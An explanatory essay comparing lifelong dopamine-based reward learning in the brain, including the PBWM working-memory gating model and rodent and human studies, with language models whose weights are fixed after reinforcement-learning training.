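# Lifelong reward learning in the brain and fixed weights in reasoning language models

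## What is being compared: learning in the brain and in a language model

In reinforcement learning, behaviour that leads to reward becomes more likely, and behaviour that leads to punishment becomes less likely. Psychologists developed the idea by studying animals, computer scientists turned it into algorithms, and engineers now use those algorithms to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Reward can therefore shape part of the behaviour of both a brain and a language model. But a person keeps learning from outcomes throughout life, while a language model normally learns from reward during training, which its developer ends before releasing the model to the public.

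### Thoughts that reward can strengthen

The classic experiments studied visible actions, such as a cat escaping from a puzzle box, but many choices involve no visible action. *Human subthalamic nucleus activity during non-motor decision making* gives the example of a dinner guest who decides that somebody's name is worth trying to remember, a choice that may be useful an hour later. An influential claim in neuroscience is that the brain learns to make such choices in the same way as it learns to make movements. On this view, if keeping a certain kind of item in mind has led to good outcomes, the brain becomes more likely to keep such items in mind again.

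The claim involves three parts of the brain. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, supports working memory, which keeps a small set of items active for use, such as a phone number between reading and dialling it. The striatum lies deeper and receives most of the input to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that researchers have long linked to starting and suppressing movement. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in the striatum and elsewhere.

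*Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* gives the anatomical argument for joining the three. The loops between the basal ganglia and the motor areas of the cortex closely resemble the loops between the basal ganglia and the prefrontal cortex. Circuits that select one movement from several could therefore also select which item stays active in working memory, and the reinforcement that teaches an animal which actions lead to reward could also teach it what to remember. This selection, called gating, determines whether an item enters working memory, stays there, or influences behaviour. *Making working memory work* (2006) presents a computational model of the prefrontal cortex based on this kind of reinforcement learning.

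Brain scans are consistent with the anatomy. *Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* found more activity in the midbrain, basal ganglia, thalamus (a relay to the cortex) and prefrontal cortex when people replaced old information in working memory with new. This finding can't show that people learned from reward what to let into working memory, which is the most important part of the claim here.

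### Reward prediction error

A reward that an animal fully expected gives it no new information, so reward alone is a poor teaching signal. The reward prediction error is more useful. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) defines it as the reward received minus the reward predicted.

Suppose a light comes on and a monkey then gets 4 drops of juice. The first time, the monkey predicts nothing, so the error is 4 − 0 = +4. If each error moves the prediction halfway towards the amount received, the monkey now predicts 2 drops, and the next 4 drops give an error of +2. The prediction then rises to 3 and the error falls to +1. This continues until the prediction is close to 4, the error is close to zero and learning stops. If the juice then doesn't come, the error is 0 − 4 = −4 and the prediction falls. In symbols, V ← V + α(r − V), where V is the prediction, r the reward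 and α the learning rate, here one half.

Dopamine neurons behave much as if they computed this quantity. According to Schultz, they fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, pause briefly when it is worse, and do not respond when it is just as predicted. The same 4 drops would cause a burst in a monkey that predicted 2 and a pause in one that predicted 6. The neurons also respond to cues that predict reward, such as the light. This matters for the claim about thoughts because a thought usually comes some time before any reward it helps to earn, so the brain needs some way to apply the teaching signal to the earlier thought.

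Causal evidence also supports the theory. Rats normally learn little about a new cue if an old one already predicts the reward, presumably because there is no prediction error left to learn from. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons, the rats did learn about the new cue. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) counts this among the main confirmations of the theory.

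They also think the theory may not hold in its standard form. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the neurons in the founding experiments followed the pattern, and later work found that dopamine mediates some learning that involves no reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, a 2026 mouse study, found that the amount mice learned from each pairing of cue and reward was directly proportional to the time between rewards. If this rule holds generally, a mouse should learn about as much from an hour with 6 pairings as from an hour with 60, which the simple formula above would not predict. It is therefore unclear exactly what dopamine signals. The comparison with language models needs only the weaker claim that dopamine signals follow events closely and change what an animal learns from them as it goes about its life.

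### Weights and activations

Learning requires a lasting change in the system that learns. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes an artificial neural network as a mass of interconnected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. The brain's counterpart to these weights is the strength of its synapses, the junctions between neurons.

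Activations are the temporary activity of the network while it processes an input. They change with every word, even when the weights stay fixed. The skill of dialling a phone number is stored in the synapses, whereas a number held in mind is, in the gating account, a pattern of sustained firing and so resembles an activation.

A language model's activations at any moment depend on its context window, which is the text it can read at one time, including its own earlier output. If a user tells a chatbot that their firm writes the day before the month in dates, the chatbot will probably do so for the rest of the conversation. This is in-context learning, which means improvement caused by the text in the context window while the weights stay fixed. The improvement is lost when a new conversation starts, unless software has saved a note and puts it back into the window.

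The distinction between weights and activations is sharper in a language model than in the brain. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on how AI systems might keep improving after training, points out that changes at synapses can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. A language model has nothing in between the conversation it is reading and the weights it came with. Comparing weights to synapses is therefore a fair first approximation, but it fits short-lived synaptic changes poorly.

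### The life of a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes such models as generating and comparing several outcomes before they select one. Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Midtraining often follows, to ease the shift from general text to the more specialised material of later stages, and then supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics and programming the score is often a verifiable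 reward, which is computed by an automatic check, such as whether the answer matches a known one or the code passes a test. Reinforcement learning shapes the policy, the rule in the weights that gives each possible action its probability in each situation. For a language model, the action is the next piece of text. During training the developer saves checkpoints, versions of the weights that it can test, and eventually releases one.

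After release, the weights normally stay as they are. According to Transformer, telling the model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Researchers have begun to report exceptions in the laboratory. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its 27 billion weights and raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate across sessions. Nobody appears to have replicated the result.

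### Three meanings of "online"

People who study learning use the word "online" in different ways. In the study of animals and people, a learner is online if it updates after each outcome, in whatever order outcomes occur. Pisupati and Niv, in *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, contrast this with machine-learning methods that need examples drawn at random from a world that doesn't change.

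For engineers who train language models, "online" mostly describes where the training data come from. *BPO* (2024) counts training as online if the model learns from samples produced by its own intermediate versions, and as offline if it learns from a fixed collection made beforehand. On-policy training is the strict case, in which the current version of the model produces every sample. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) instead separates the two terms, using "on-policy" to describe the source of the training text and "online" to describe whether fresh interaction continues while the model learns.

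The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) found no agreed definition of "online" training. According to the survey, some researchers don't call training "online" if a fixed reward model (a second network that scores the answers) supplies the rewards, because a fixed scorer cannot keep up with a changing environment. The survey sets this aside for simplicity, but the objection is reasonable, and it applies more strongly to a comparison with an animal, whose environment does change.

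The engineers' distinction between online and offline training affects results. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models offline, fully online and "semi-online", an intermediate method, on mathematics and on following instructions. The online and semi-online models did about equally well, and both did far better than the offline ones. So a model gains a good deal from practising on its own recent attempts, even if they don't come from its latest version.

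From here on, "online learning" means changing the learner as each outcome arrives during ordinary use. In everyday speech, "online" means running on the internet, and a chatbot can be online in this sense without learning anything. *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) uses the word in two senses. Its "online" reinforcement updates a model with immediate rewards during training, while the operators of its "online services" can store feedback, retrain the model on it and redeploy it from time to time. Neuroscientists also use "online" to describe information kept active in working memory.

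The engineers define "online" without reference to release, so reinforcement learning can be online in their sense and still end before the model is released. In a typical round, the current model attempts a batch of problems chosen by the developer, a checker marks the answers, and the algorithm uses the scores to change the weights. The changed model then attempts the next batch. The feedback arrives in real time, but it comes from a checker inside the training run, and the rounds continue only while the developer keeps the run going. The developer then picks a checkpoint and releases it. The released model produces many more answers than it did in training, but the algorithm no longer changes its weights. If a user corrects a mistake and later opens a new conversation, the model still has the same weights.

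### Six questions

Sources disagree about whether a model that saves notes for itself is learning. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to weights, and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* treats written notes as one of several ways to partly achieve the same result. If only weight changes count, most substitutes for the brain's arrangement fail by definition, and we learn nothing about what they can do. Six narrower questions are more useful, since a given arrangement may do well on some and badly on others.

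1. Does reward drive the change? A model that picks up a user's date format from an instruction has changed its behaviour, but no reward was involved. Brains also learn without reward: animals that explore a place freely, with nothing to gain, can use what they found there later on.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? In the juice example the prediction moves after every trial. Feedback that a company stores for its next training run may take months to have any effect, and the user who gave it may never see the benefit.

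3. Does the change last without re-reading? A changed weight acts on every later input, whether or not anything calls it up. A note does nothing until it is back in the context window, and somebody or something has to put it there.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next, or only what is in store? A saved phone number adds a fact. A habit of checking the units before answering alters the course of the reasoning itself, and this is the kind of change that the gating account is about. The line isn't always clean, because a note can contain advice on how to think.

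5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Two things can go wrong. In catastrophic forgetting, training on something new destroys earlier abilities. In loss of plasticity, long training leaves a network less able to learn anything further. Transformer calls forgetting as inevitable in large language models as it ever was. That looks too strong. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* observes that developers train these models in several very different stages, one after another, which could not work if each stage wiped out the last, and that larger models forget less. The essay finds a greater weakness elsewhere, in how little the tasks a model has already learned help it to master a wholly new domain. Nor is perfect retention the ideal. Pisupati and Niv give the example of a grocery store that moves the cookies during construction work in their aisle: a shopper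 who still remembers the old location can use it again at once when the work is over. They also describe people whose fear of a threat comes back long after the threat has gone, because the old association was still intact.

6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience or from pooled experience? An animal's synapses change with what happens to that animal. A language model's weights draw on the writing of millions of people and on vast numbers of practice attempts, and every user gets the same copy. Pooling has obvious advantages, since no single person could read or practise so much. It also means that what one user's work has taught, about one firm or one research problem, normally has no place in the weights, and giving each user a separately updated set is still expensive and technically awkward.

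## How dopamine trains the gate to working memory

Working memory has to keep an item intact despite distractions but also let a new one in quickly when it matters, and these two jobs conflict. Someone keeping a phone number in mind while crossing a room must hold on to it through a passing remark, but change the last digit at once if a colleague calls out a correction. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, in *Computational Neuroscientific Models of Working Memory*, describe gating as a way to switch between the two jobs. A closed gate protects the contents of memory, and opening it allows new information to replace them. Artificial networks have used the same solution since 1997, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced long short-term memory, a design with trainable gates that control what enters and leaves.

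Hazy and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the basal ganglia circuits that open the gates to working memory. Some early theories held that dopamine itself was the gate, since it affects how stable prefrontal activity is. Hazy and colleagues object that dopamine neurons fire in similar ways and reach widely across the prefrontal cortex, so a burst would probably destabilize everything in working memory, even if only one digit of a number needed to change. The basal ganglia look better suited to gating because each of their parallel loops with the frontal cortex could open its own gate.

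### The circuit

Randall O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a simulation of this idea in *Making working memory work* (2006). Researchers call the model PBWM, for "prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia working memory". In *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025), Soni and Frank describe how the parts of a recent version interact.

The model divides the prefrontal cortex into stripes, clusters of neurons that connect closely with one another but not with other clusters. Each stripe stores information separately. Neurons in its upper layers respond to sensory input, and their response fades when the stimulus goes. Neurons in its deep layers can stay active after that because they excite one another. Good evidence from animals supports this part of the model. Hazy and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues blocked NMDA receptors on the neurons that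 sustain such activity in monkeys. The sustained firing stopped, and the monkeys did worse on a test of spatial memory.

Each stripe has its own Go and NoGo neurons in the striatum. The gate is closed by default because the output nuclei of the basal ganglia inhibit the thalamus. Go neurons release the thalamus by inhibiting those nuclei, and NoGo neurons oppose this. If Go activity exceeds NoGo activity for a stripe, the thalamus and that stripe start to excite each other, and the stripe's deep layers capture whatever its upper layers are representing at that moment, while the other stripes keep their existing contents.

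A second set of gates controls output. An item can be stored in a stripe without affecting behaviour until its output gate opens. The network therefore has to determine whether to store an item, which stripe to put it in, and which stored item to use when responding. Soni and Frank call the combination a gating policy. It is a policy in the same sense as a language model's, except that its actions are internal.

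### The 1-2-AX task

O'Reilly and Frank tested the model on a task that no single gate could handle. The network receives a stream of numbers and letters. The target is an A followed by an X if the most recent number was a 1, or a B followed by a Y if it was a 2. The table shows what a well-trained network would keep in two stripes during a short stream.

| Item shown | Number store | Letter store | Is it a target? |
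|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | empty | no |
| B | 1 | B | no |
| Y | 1 | B | no |
| A | 1 | A | no |
| X | 1 | A | yes |
| 2 | 2 | A | no |
| A | 2 | A | no |
| X | 2 | A | no |

The sequence A, X appears twice and needs a different response each time, so the network has to keep the last number in memory. It also has to replace B with A in the letter store without disturbing the 1. With a single gate, storing the A would erase the 1, and the network could not determine the correct response to the X that follows.

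The network has to learn by trial and error to reserve a stripe for numbers. At first it opens gates more or less at random, and it receives a reward when its response is correct. Learning is difficult because the important decision, to store the 1, came four items before the rewarded response.

### How a reward reaches an earlier decision

PBWM bridges the gap with eligibility traces. A synapse that took part in a recent gating decision carries a chemical tag, which fades with time. When dopamine later signals a reward prediction error, the synapse changes in proportion to whatever is left of the tag. Lloyd, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to use working memory*, use the same principle in a simpler model, where the update is:

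weight change = learning rate × prediction error × eligibility trace

Suppose the network predicted a reward of 0.4 and received 1, so the error is 0.6. The learning rate is 0.1, and the trace on a synapse that helped store the digit 1 has faded to 0.5. The weight changes by 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.03, from 0.20 to 0.23. A synapse that was active just before the reward still has a trace of 1, so its weight increases by 0.06. A synapse that took no part has a trace of zero, so its weight does not change.

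Neuroscientists call this a three-factor rule because it depends on the sending neuron, the receiving neuron and dopamine. The joint activity of the two neurons leaves the trace, and dopamine supplies the error. In PBWM, a dopamine burst strengthens the Go synapses behind recent gating decisions. A dip after a mistake strengthens the NoGo synapses, which then oppose the same decision more strongly the next time.

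The rule is crude because it rewards every decision that came shortly before a good outcome, including useless ones. If the network happened to store an irrelevant letter just before a correct response, that habit gets stronger. The method works because useless decisions come before failures as well as successes, so their gains and losses tend to cancel out over many trials. The need for many trials is one reason such learning is slow.

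Traces also fade quickly. A trace that halves with each new item has about 3 per cent of its strength left after five items, so even a large reward then hardly changes the synapse. Lloyd and colleagues' algorithms use learned predictions to bridge longer gaps. A situation that usually leads to reward acquires value, and reaching it immediately produces a prediction error that can train the decisions just before it. Dopamine neurons respond to cues that predict reward, so the brain could plausibly do something similar.

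### Gating policies under different loads

Soni and Frank tested whether a network trained this way would adapt its gating policy to the amount it had to remember, using a simulation of a standard visual memory task. In the task, a person sees several coloured bars at different angles, then a grey bar at one of those angles, and has to pick the colour that went with that angle on a continuous colour wheel. The network saw the colours one at a time, each with its angle. It received a larger reward the closer its answer was to the true colour, and a negative reward for a large error.

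The network had only two stripes but had to remember up to 2, 3 or 4 colours. One stripe received each colour exactly as it appeared. The other received its input from a layer that pulled a new colour towards a similar one already in memory, so that two shades of blue could merge into a single blue halfway between them. Soni and Frank call this chunking. It saves space but loses some precision, as when a shopper remembers "fruit" instead of oranges and bananas. The network could store colours without chunking them, and had to learn from reward which stripe to use for what. Each network trained for 50,000 trials, and the researchers averaged the results over at least 80 networks with different random starting weights.

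The measure of a network's learned preference for a stripe is (Go − NoGo) ÷ (Go + NoGo), where Go is the total weight of the synapses that open the stripe's gate and NoGo is the total weight of those that keep it shut. Negative results count as zero. If Go is 6 and NoGo is 4, the preference is 0.2. With two colours to remember, the networks slightly preferred the exact stripe. With three, training moved the preference to the chunking stripe, and with four the shift was earlier and stronger.

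With this change of policy, networks that could chunk guessed less often on sets of three or four colours than networks with two ordinary stripes, and were more likely to recall a colour precisely. They also did better on colours that had not been merged, because when the other colours in a set were similar, the networks could store them together and leave the second stripe free for the one that differed.

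The networks without chunking often left a stripe empty, rather than filling both and guessing the rest as one would expect. With two stripes and four colours, a network that can't merge colours has to guess about half the time even if it stores two of them perfectly. Wrong guesses produce dopamine dips, which punish the decisions to store, even though those decisions were sensible and would have been rewarded if the test had been on a different colour. Soni and Frank compare the result to "giving up". Learning from reward can thus damage a good habit of thought when the reward also depends on something else.

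Adding more stripes did not solve the problem. The researchers gave one group of ordinary networks eight stripes, twice as many as the task needed, and compared them with chunking networks that had only two. The larger networks guessed slightly less often, but when they responded, they gave precise answers less often. They opened an average of 2.53 output gates at recall, against 1.08 for two-stripe networks, and so mixed the right colour with others. With so many gates, it is hard to work out which one should get credit for a reward. Soni and Frank suggest that this difficulty, rather than a shortage of neurons, may be why human working memory is so small. The idea is attractive, but the evidence so far comes from one kind of simulated network.

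### When dopamine signals are too weak or unbalanced

The learned policies depended on the full range of dopamine signals. Soni and Frank varied the strength of bursts and dips separately, again with 80 networks for each combination. For two colours, the networks performed best when bursts and dips had about equal weight. For three or four, they performed best when bursts had somewhat more weight, presumably because successes were rarer and the networks had to learn more from each one.

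When dips were much stronger than bursts, the chunking networks no longer reliably used both stripes and lost their advantage. With bursts and dips both set to a moderate 0.6, they used both stripes for two colours and kept using the chunking stripe at every load. Chunking partly protected the networks from weaker imbalances, because a stripe used for many colours has more chances to be rewarded.

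Soni and Frank relate these results to the working memory problems of people with Parkinson's disease, ADHD and schizophrenia, all of which involve altered dopamine signalling. They suggest that some patients might have enough storage but a badly trained gate. This hypothesis would have to be tested in patients, because the simulations only show that a bad dopamine balance would be enough to cause such a problem in a system like PBWM.

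The study's design limits what we can learn from it about lifelong learning. Each network trained on a single load, so the different policies belong to different networks, and no network had to revise its policy when the load changed. The researchers also measured performance after long training, when behaviour had settled. In that respect, the simulation resembles training and releasing a language model more than lifelong learning. Reward trained only the gates. The network learned to produce the right colour by comparing its output with the correct answer, which is closer to supervised fine-tuning.

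People seem to adjust how much they chunk from trial to trial, depending on the reward they have just received. Soni and Frank cite an earlier experiment with the colour wheel that found this. They also cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, develop a gating policy like PBWM's when researchers train them on working memory tasks. If so, a language model can have something like a gate, and the difference from the brain would be when reward can train it.

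### Rats that learned a rule and then its opposite

Lloyd and colleagues tested the gating idea against how six rats learned a maze task. In each trial, a barrier first guided the rat left or right, and the rat then walked down a central arm and chose a direction for itself. At first the reward was always on the side of the guided turn, so the rats had to remember which way they had gone. They learned this slowly, taking between 17 and 25 sessions of about 36 trials each to reach at least 85 per cent correct in three sessions. The researchers then moved the reward to the opposite side. All six rats learned the new rule faster than the old one, and none took more than 12 sessions to reach 80 per cent correct.

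In the model, one learner controls movement and another controls a memory that can hold a single observation. At each step, the memory learner either keeps the stored observation or replaces it with what the rat now sees. Both learn from the same reward at the same rate, but movement choices change faster because the choice of left or right comes immediately before the reward, when its trace is still fresh. The trace of the decision to store the guided turn, made several steps earlier, has mostly faded by then.

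After the reversal, a rat still needs to remember the guided turn but has to respond to it differently. The model's movement choices change quickly, so it can correct them before repeated errors do much harm to the memory habit. It then learns the second rule faster because it has already learned to remember the turn. To check this explanation, the researchers refitted the model with traces that didn't fade within a trial, and the advantage disappeared.

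Lloyd and colleagues fitted the model only to the rats' learning before the reversal, so the reversal was a fair test, and the model passed it. But its success depended on the algorithm, SARSA, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. A standard actor-critic, which learns the value of situations separately from its preferences among actions, fell well below chance after the reversal and needed about as long to learn the new rule as the old one. Its preferences had no upper limit and had grown so strong that they took a long time to undo. When the researchers limited them to values between 0 and 1, this version relearned faster too. According to Lloyd and colleagues, PBWM is a neural form of actor-critic, so the rat results support the general idea of a trained gate better than they support PBWM in particular.

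Even the successful version of the model learned more slowly than the rats on many runs. It also can't store an old rule and bring it back, because every new rule overwrites its single set of values. In experiments with repeated reversals, animals adapt faster each time, and some eventually switch after a single trial. Switching that fast may depend on prefrontal activity instead of new synaptic changes.

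The simulations also produced two memory strategies that nobody had built in. Some runs learned to remember both guided turns. Most, about 70 per cent with SARSA and 80 per cent with the actor-critic, learned to remember only one, such as the right turn, and treated the absence of that memory as a sign that the turn had been left. Both strategies earn the reward, so reward can train two learners to behave identically while they hold different information in working memory.

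### Gating habits in people

If gating is a learned skill, people should carry it from one task to another, and this will sometimes hurt their performance. For example, a waiter who always hears the table number before the order can store the number first and then listen only for what that table needs. If the number starts to come last, he has to hold the whole order in mind until he hears it, and his old habit makes that harder.

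Badre (2024), in *Cognitive Control*, describes experimental evidence that people's ability to adapt quickly to a change in a task depended on whether they adopted the right gating policy. Those who brought the wrong policy from an earlier task performed inefficiently. The effect did not depend on whether the stimuli or rules had changed. People had apparently learned when to take information in and when to use it, which is more general than a set of responses.

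In other experiments that Badre reviews, people discover the structure of a task through reward. They learn to treat one feature, such as colour, as the context that determines how to respond to the others, then apply the same structure to new material. Some do so even when the structure offers no advantage.

These findings fit PBWM well, but behaviour alone can't show that dopamine trained the policy through striatal synapses, because people can also work out a strategy by thinking about the task. Badre says that brain imaging and studies of patients support a role for the basal ganglia in gating, and that other evidence supports the assumption that dopamine modulates the circuit. Soni and Frank add experiments on rodents in which interfering with the striatum or thalamus disrupted working memory. There is therefore fairly strong evidence that these structures take part in gating, but the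 evidence that reward gradually builds a person's gating policy is more indirect.

Practice may also improve thinking by letting an expert retrieve a single combined representation of a goal, a stimulus and a response instead of operating several gates in turn. Brain recordings suggest that people form these combinations, and Badre reports that their strength was among the best predictors of how fast people responded on a given trial. He thinks the brain probably uses both methods, with separate components most useful early in learning and combined representations taking over with practice.

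### A brain scan that did not find the gate opening

*Investigating working memory updating processes of the human subcortex using 7T MRI* presents the most direct challenge to striatal gating. Its scans, described earlier, showed activity when people replaced old information, but none in the striatum when the gate was supposed to open.

The researchers scanned 37 people and analysed data from 35. Each person saw a series of Xs and Os in coloured frames and said whether each letter matched the one in memory. After a red frame, the new letter replaced the one in memory, and after a blue frame, the old letter stayed. The researchers measured gate opening by comparing red trials that followed a blue trial with red trials that followed another red one. Responses were slower on red trials that followed a blue one (0.916 seconds, compared with 0.856) and less accurate (92.0 per cent, compared with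 96.2). But when the researchers averaged the signal over each brain region, they found moderate evidence against activity linked to gate opening in most of the basal ganglia and midbrain. The evidence on the thalamus was inconclusive.

An earlier study by Nir-Cohen and colleagues, which used the same task and a weaker 3-tesla scanner, found striatal activity during gate opening. The newer study had better images of the deep brain but fewer trials. It also found some subcortical activity during gate opening, when a separate whole-brain analysis showed activation in the thalamus, the midbrain and the left subthalamic nucleus, part of the basal ganglia.

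The larger problem is that the comparison may not isolate gating in PBWM's sense. In PBWM, the gate is closed by default and opens briefly whenever an item has to go in. If the striatum opened it on every red trial, subtracting one set of red trials from another would cancel out the signal the researchers were looking for. And on half of the gate-opening trials, the new letter was the same as the old one, so there was nothing new to store. One peer reviewer raised this last point and noted that people had to remember only a single letter. The researchers accept that their measure doesn't fully match the model, and say the model's predictions about striatal gating could still be correct.

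Their positive findings are easier to reconcile with PBWM. They found moderate evidence of activity in the striatum on both sides of the brain when a new letter replaced an old one, which is when the gate should be open according to PBWM. But the scanner measures blood oxygen, not dopamine, and the task didn't vary reward. The study therefore provides evidence about which structures are active while a person updates working memory, but it could not have detected whether past rewards had trained them.

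### Answers to the six questions

1. Does reward drive the change? In PBWM and the rat model it does, through prediction errors. Whether it does so in people is likely, given how they adjust their chunking after reward, but nobody in the studies above watched dopamine change a person's gating synapses.

2. How soon after the outcome does the change come? Immediately. Each reward or error adjusts the synapses that still carry a trace, although a reliable policy can take hundreds of trials in a rat and thousands in a simulation.

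3. Does the change last without re-reading? Yes, because it is in the synapses. The network doesn't need to recall the trial that taught it to store a number.

4. Does it alter which thought comes next? It alters which items enter working memory and which of them guide the response. PBWM selects among items that the senses supply, though, and it doesn't explain how a person comes up with a new idea.

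5. Can later learning build on earlier learning without loss? Only partly. The rat model reuses its memory habit after a reversal but overwrites the old rule, and people sometimes carry over a gating policy that no longer suits the task.

6. Does the change come from the learner's own experience? Entirely. Each rat and each simulated network learned from its own trials, and two learners with the same rewards could end up remembering different things.

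## Whether reward keeps reshaping thought in the adult brain

Most of the evidence for a dopamine-trained gate comes from simulations and short experiments. The contrast with language models depends on a stronger claim, that rewards keep changing how people think throughout adult life, and that these changes happen as the rewards arrive. No single experiment could test all of that, so the evidence comes from separate studies of animals and of adults at different ages.

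### Mice that learned to repeat a pattern of brain activity

In 1898 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed the law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that lead to reward. In *Evidence for a neural law of effect* (2018), Athalye, Santos and colleagues tested whether the law also applies to brain activity. They let mice trigger their own dopamine neurons by producing a particular pattern of activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement.

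The researchers put electrodes in each mouse's motor cortex and arbitrarily chose two groups of two to four neurons. Every half second, a computer rated each group's activity from 1 (unusually low for that group) to 4 (unusually high), subtracted one rating from the other, and played a different tone for each of the seven possible differences. When the first group was very active and the second very quiet, the mouse heard the lowest tone, and 1.5 seconds later a laser stimulated dopamine neurons in its midbrain for two seconds. The opposite pattern produced the highest tone and no stimulation. The two patterns were equally common in the mice's spontaneous activity, and the researchers recalibrated the ratings every day so that the chance of producing either one stayed the same.

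Ten mice had dopamine neurons that responded to the laser. Six control mice went through the same procedure, but their neurons carried only a fluorescent protein, so the light had no effect on them. Over four daily sessions, the ten mice came to produce the stimulated pattern more often. From the second session, they produced it significantly more often than chance would predict, which the controls never did.

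The activity that led up to the pattern changed too. A neuron shares part of the variation in its firing with other neurons, presumably because they receive common input. In five of the ten mice, this shared part grew and gradually lined up with the difference between the groups of neurons that controlled the tone. It did not grow in other neurons recorded nearby. The same five mice clearly preferred the stimulated pattern to its opposite in both of the last two sessions. The other five produced the stimulated pattern more often as a group, but their preference for it over the opposite pattern did not improve, at least within the four days.

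The study shows cause and effect because the experimenters chose the pattern and controlled the dopamine neurons. Rui Costa, one of the study's senior researchers, says in the Zuckerman Institute's *In Pursuit of Pleasure, Brain Learns to Hit the Repeat Button* that the results were in some ways "entirely expected", but that nobody had tested the idea before.

Athalye and colleagues think the learning probably depended on circuits linking the cortex and the basal ganglia, since the stimulation did not change the average firing of the motor cortex neurons. A later mouse experiment supports this. According to *Post-processed data for: Dopamine D1 receptor activation in the striatum* (2024), activating one type of dopamine receptor in the striatum is enough to reinforce the cortical pattern that preceded it. The researchers activated the receptors with light, and their comparison conditions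 included delayed and random activation.

### How far a motor pattern can stand for a thought

Motor cortex activity normally helps to produce movement, so the mice might have learned a movement too small to notice. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that the stimulation reinforced visible movements or a preference for one part of the box, but they say they can't completely rule out very subtle movements.

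Neely, Koralek and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of vision (*Volitional Modulation of Primary Visual Cortex Activity Requires the Basal Ganglia*, 2018). Rats used two pairs of neurons to control a tone and received a reward for reaching a target tone. They succeeded on 39.6 per cent of trials in the first three sessions and 67.2 per cent in the last three, against about 30 per cent by chance. They could learn this in total darkness, so the patterns of neural activity did not depend on what the rats saw. When the researchers gave rewards at random times instead, success fell from 64.5 to 43.1 per cent, and it recovered once reaching the target earned rewards again.

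Visual activity in the dark is arguably more like imagining than moving, so it is a better stand-in for thought, though still very different from a train of reasoning. The animals could hear how close they were to the target, and the rats did not learn when the researchers muted the tone. A person working on a difficult problem usually has no such feedback. The experiments show that reward can select activity inside the brain. The claim that it selects ideas in the same way is an inference that relies on the similarity between the brain's motor and prefrontal loops.

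### Working memory training in adults

Adults improve at working memory tasks with practice, and the practice may alter their dopamine response. *Increased dopamine release after working-memory updating training* (Bäckman, Waris and colleagues, 2017) compared 14 young men who trained for five weeks, in three 45-minute sessions a week, with 14 who did not. In the main test, a list of letters stopped without warning and the men had to recall the last four. The trained group's accuracy rose from 52 to 83 per cent, and the other group's from 48 to 56.

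The researchers measured dopamine indirectly, with a brain scan that tracks a radioactive substance binding to dopamine receptors. Dopamine competes for the same receptors, so less binding suggests that the brain is releasing more dopamine. After training, binding in the trained group's striatum fell during the letter test. It also fell during a test the men had not practised, in which they had to say whether a digit matched the one three places earlier. But the trained group's scores on this second test improved no more than the other group's, with both gaining about 12 percentage points.

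Bäckman and colleagues suggest that extra dopamine release may be necessary for a skill to transfer to a new task, but not sufficient. They also point out that the men were already good at the digit test, which left little room to improve. The dopamine result is tentative because the groups were small and the effect was not significant at the exact location where the team had found it in an earlier study. Takeuchi, Taki and colleagues (2014) used an even less direct measure in *Working memory training impacts the mean diffusivity in the dopaminergic system*, linking such training to a change in how water moves through the tissue of the dopamine system.

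Another limitation of these studies is that they test whether practice changes the dopamine system, not whether dopamine changes what people do with working memory, as in the gating account. According to the reviews that Bäckman and colleagues cite, people improve on the tasks they practise but show little or no gain in reasoning or intelligence. If reward does train habits of thought in adults, a few weeks of practice doesn't seem to produce very general ones.

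### Feedback on how people plan

Lieder and colleagues study whether people can learn from reward how to plan, a question closer to the claim about thought. They treat planning as a series of decisions about what to consider next, and call the proposed learning process metacognitive reinforcement learning. To make these decisions visible, they use a task in which people click to find out what a possible move would bring, and they count each click as one step of planning.

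*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* describes an experiment in which 164 people each solved 30 three-move planning problems. One group received no feedback. Another was told after each move whether a better one had been available, and had to wait longer after worse mistakes. A third group received feedback after every click on how good the click was as a planning step.

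*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* explains how to calculate this kind of feedback:

loss(b, c) = max Q(b, c′) − Q(b, c)

Here b is what the person knows so far, c is the click they chose, and Q is the value of a click minus its cost. The maximum is over all the clicks c′ they could have chosen. If the best click was worth 8 points and the person chose one worth 5, the loss is 3. The person then has to wait for a time that depends on the loss, while the program highlights the best click.

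The highlighting makes this method less useful as a test of reinforcement, because someone who plans better afterwards may have learned from the penalty or simply followed the advice. Lieder and colleagues argue only that if people learn to plan by reinforcement, methods that speed up reinforcement learning in robots should help people too. Feedback on moves is closer to ordinary life, where people find out how a decision turned out but nobody scores the thoughts that led to it.

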